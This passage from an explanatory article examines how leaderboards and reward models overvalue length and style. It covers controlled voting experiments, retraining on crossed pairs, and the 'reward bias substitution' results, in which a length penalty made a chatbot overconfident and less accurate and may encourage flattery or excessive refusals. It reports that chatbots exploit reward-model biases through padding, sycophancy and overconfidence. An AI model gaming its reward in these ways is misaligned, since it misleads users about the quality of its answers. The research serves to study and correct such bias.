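2. Cut the repetition and filler from each answer but keep every claim, and check the result claim by claim. This uses the padding that models actually produce, not padding that an editor invents.
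3. Replace the most useful advice in both versions with something less relevant. Each request now has four answers, which cross content with length.
4. Have the site's own users compare them, and estimate the effect of padding at each level of content.
5. Fit the original regression again with the length coefficient fixed at the experimental value, so that only the models' scores change.

Suppose 1,000 independent votes compare padded answers with trimmed ones, and the padded version wins 52.5%, a log-odds of 0.1. The standard error is about 2/√1,000 = 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.22. The interval includes zero, so these votes can't establish that padding helps, but it excludes the 0.4 from the ordinary votes. A leaderboard that used 0.1 instead of 0.4 would subtract 17 points rather than 69 for 100 extra words.

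The experiment has to measure length in the same units as the regression, because under Arena's formula 100 extra words count for far more in a short answer than in a long one. If padding helps weak answers much more than strong ones, or if its effect differs between quick tips and full explanations, a single corrected coefficient will still be wrong for some votes.

A leaderboard could also run the test on its live site. When a visitor asks a question, the site would occasionally show one model's answer beside a trimmed copy of it, in random order. The voters would then be the people who wrote the prompts, which is hard to arrange with hired raters. Arena has already converted a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons, so diverting some chats is practical. If an automatic editor did the trimming, it would need regular checks to make sure it wasn't removing content. LMSYS said in 2024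 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown. The results of a single trial would not hold permanently, because the value of 100 extra words depends on who is asking and on what the current models put in them.

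## Training reward models on controlled comparisons

A leaderboard can subtract an estimated style effect after people vote, but a reward model has to weight style correctly before chatbot training starts. Developers can add controlled pairs to the reward model's training data so that it relies less on a cue such as length. Reducing that reliance doesn't guarantee a better chatbot, and few researchers have checked whether it produces one.

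### How a small preference grows

A reward model learns to predict people's choices from any feature that helps. If better answers are usually tidier, tidiness helps, and it is much easier to detect than correctness. In the 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. In their edited pairs, having more of a style property correlated at −0.12 on average with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's, so the reward model clearly favored added style that people mildly disliked.

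Training a chatbot on the scores magnifies the preference further. Developers usually reward high scores while penalizing the chatbot for moving far from its starting version. In theory, the best result of this training is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to write a plain answer or a padded one, and the reward model scores the padded one 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to winning only 55% of comparisons. But with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the padded answer by e² ≈ 7.4, so the chatbot writes it 88% of the time.

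Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but it moves toward it. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that reward scores rose strongly with length across 4,000 chatbot outputs. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues trained a chatbot with an ordinary reward model, and its average answer grew from 198 to 261 tokens.

### Four kinds of training pair

| Pair for the request about the proofing basket | Label | What the reward model can learn |
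|---|---|---|
| Good plain advice, poor padded advice | Good advice wins | Padding doesn't make up for poor advice |
| The same advice, plain and padded | Tie | Padding is worth nothing |
| Rice flour, icing sugar, in the same style | Rice flour wins | Correctness matters |
| Advice about the basket, advice about a tin | Basket advice wins | Fit matters |

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the first kind. They took pairs in which neither answer had the property in question, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. *RewardExplainer* uses a similar method after searching for the reward model's biases. This saves labor because nobody has to judge the new pairs. But the added property always appears in the losing answer, so the reward model may learn to treat it as a fault.

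Ties avoid that problem. If *d* is the difference between two scores and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, developers can count a tie as half a win for each answer and minimize

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This is lowest when *d* is zero. But a tie is also the wrong label if people prefer one version. Developers could replace the halves with the vote shares from a controlled experiment. If 34% of people chose the longer version, the reward model would learn to give it a slightly lower score.

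*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines pairs that differ mainly in one content attribute with pairs labelled as ties. Each tie places two answers under an unrelated request, such as both bread answers under a question about income tax. Neither answer helps, so bullet points should not raise the score of either. The method also places its edited answers under unrelated requests, so that the reward model learns to ignore style changes that the editing introduced by accident. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, also generates pairs designed to separate content from verbosity.

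RRM, an earlier method, trains the reward model on answers taken from other requests and labels them as losers, which directly rewards answers that fit the request. Answers taken from similar requests would probably teach a reward model more than answers taken from unrelated ones.

### Results of retraining

After retraining on the new pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The reward models and people also chose the version with more of a property at closer rates, with the average gap falling from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

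| Property | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

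The overall drop in disagreement with human judgment came entirely from vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not overvalued structure or flattery to begin with, so penalizing these properties increased disagreement, although these increases could be due to chance.

The researchers also retrained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. The results for jargon and vagueness also moved toward the human figures. Scores on a general benchmark fell by about 0.9%.

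GPT-4o made both the training and test edits using the same instructions, so the retrained models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of padding an answer. Testing them on edits by people or another model would show whether the improvement generalizes. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot on the corrected scores.

### Prompts where length matters

Another approach gives the reward model one output for length and another for quality, then discards the length output when training the chatbot. Bu and colleagues argue that this removes too much, because some questions need long answers. Their own reward model keeps both outputs and learns from the prompt how much length should count:

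r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) × l(x, y)

Here *q* is the quality score, *l* the length score and *w* the weight for that prompt. During training, they push the correlation between *q* and the number of tokens toward zero. They compared this model with three others on questions from a public preference dataset:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Trained chatbot's average length (tokens) |
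|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| Length output discarded | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

Bu and colleagues call pairs "length-sensitive" when people chose the longer answer, whether or not the question needed a long one. Any model that relies less on length will tend to make more errors on these pairs, just as a coin toss would make more errors than always choosing the longer answer. The rise in errors from 19.5% to about 45% is therefore weak evidence that the corrections removed something useful. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence, since it shows that length had helped predict people's choices.

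The chatbots' answers support the same conclusion. GPT-4o compared them with answers from a chatbot trained on the ordinary reward model. The chatbot trained without the length output won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, while the one trained with the prompt-dependent weight won 37% and lost 28%. A general preference for length can't explain the second result, because the chatbot trained on the ordinary reward model wrote longer answers.

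The accuracy advantage was less consistent. With two other base models, the prompt-dependent version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, though more accurate than the other corrections. Its weight also comes from ordinary preference data, where longer answers may contain more information. Training on requests that explicitly ask for short or long answers would give the model cleaner examples of when length is appropriate.

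### A length penalty with side effects

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested how penalizing length affects a chatbot's other habits. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, using a newer Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated the training four times at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
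|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended, but the chatbot became less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be sure of.

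Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases like this, where correcting one bias leads the chatbot to exploit another. They suggest that the penalty discouraged caveats, which take up words, and that reward models already favor confident answers. This is plausible, but they did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy, so the penalty may have made open-ended answers worse in some other way, even though multiple-choice accuracy held up.

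The size of the drop is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Researchers usually test a bias correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always show whether the correction removed the bias or only moved it, even if the set includes a perfect measure of each answer's quality.

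Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding three numbers, its length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. A correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three properties are uncorrelated, so the correction appears to work perfectly.

The result of training also depends on which properties go together in the starting chatbot's own answers. If its longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length also raises quality, and removing that reward removes the benefit. Assume that each property follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that confidence and quality are uncorrelated, and that β = 1. The training formula then gives these averages:

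| | Original reward | Corrected reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 + ρ_LC | 1 | −ρ_LC |
| Quality | 1 + ρ_LQ | 1 | −ρ_LQ |

ρ_LC and ρ_LQ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality, respectively, in the starting chatbot's answers. The proof compares four starting chatbots. The version below changes one sign so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

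| Starting chatbot | ρ_LC | ρ_LQ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same test set, reward model and correction, so their test scores are identical. Adding more test answers wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the starting chatbot.

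The proof shows that these outcomes are possible but doesn't show that they are common. Fixed tests can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning.

Case D also shows why researchers should consider how far training moves each chatbot. With β = 1, even a reward model that scored only quality would produce an average quality of 1, below the original 1.5, but it would also move the chatbot less. Halving β would move the chatbot as far as the original reward did and raise average quality to 2. A test that only ranks answers can't detect this difference in strength, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β but leaves the ranking unchanged.

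### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections for answer length with five reward models. For each request, they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. Across all answers to one set of requests, this correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037.

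Selection compares answers to the same request, though, and among those answers the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers. The selected answers got worse with two reward models and better with two others. With one reward model, accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other correction, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), finds and removes a pattern in the reward model's internal activity that distinguishes long from short answers to the same request. This weakened the correlation within requests for all five models and improved the answers that four of them selected. The fifth model's choices won 46.2% of comparisons after correction, the lowest win rate for either method. Fein and Lamparth helped develop this correction, so an independent comparison would be useful.

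Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of them the drop appeared only in the retest. Another 12 reported better outputs after training or selection but didn't measure a stated set of other biases. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the resulting outputs. None of the 30 measured confidence in the outputs.

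Other recent methods leave similar gaps. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses style-related features inside a reward model without retraining it, and reports an average gain of 7.3 percentage points on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, a fixed benchmark. *RewardExplainer* (September 2026) also tests its corrected reward models on fixed benchmarks. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does test outputs after selection and training, but corrects only for length.

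*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects several biases at once. Accuracy fell on benchmark pairs in which the preferred answer had fewer paragraphs, but in a separate test the paragraph correction improved performance on downstream alignment benchmarks. The paper suggests that the corrections may have affected one another. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on those benchmark pairs might have dropped a useful correction.

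### Using a crossed design before and after training

Training on crossed answers makes it harder for the reward model to use one style property as a substitute for another, because the properties no longer occur together.

Crossing the test answers doesn't remove the need to check the chatbot, however. The test set in the proof already has uncorrelated properties, like a perfectly crossed design, and the four outcomes still look the same. Researchers need to measure the properties again in the trained chatbot's own answers, for example as follows:

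1. Cross content with several style properties and collect human judgments. Five properties with two levels each give 32 versions of an answer, but a carefully chosen half can estimate every main effect and two-way interaction if larger interactions are negligible.
2. Train the reward model on some of these judgments, and test it on different requests with edits by a different writer or model.
3. Use the original and corrected reward models to select or train answers from at least two different starting chatbots. Best-of-N selection is a cheap first check.
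4. Measure every style property in the new answers, including those that the correction didn't target, and compare chatbots that have moved about equally far from their starting versions.
5. Measure correctness and fit separately, without using the reward model's own scores.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalizing length could therefore encourage flattery, although in their own experiment Lamparth and colleagues found no clear change in how often the chatbot gave up a correct answer when a user challenged it. In an earlier experiment they cite, a length penalty left a different problem, excessive refusals. A fixed list of properties can miss such changes,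 so people should also read a sample of the answers and look for new patterns.

To measure how well a chatbot's answers fit their requests, researchers can swap its answers between two closely related requests, and do the same with answers it gave before training. If training only made the answers more polished, the advantage of the matched answers over the swapped ones will be about the same as before. If the answers now fit their requests better, that advantage should be larger.
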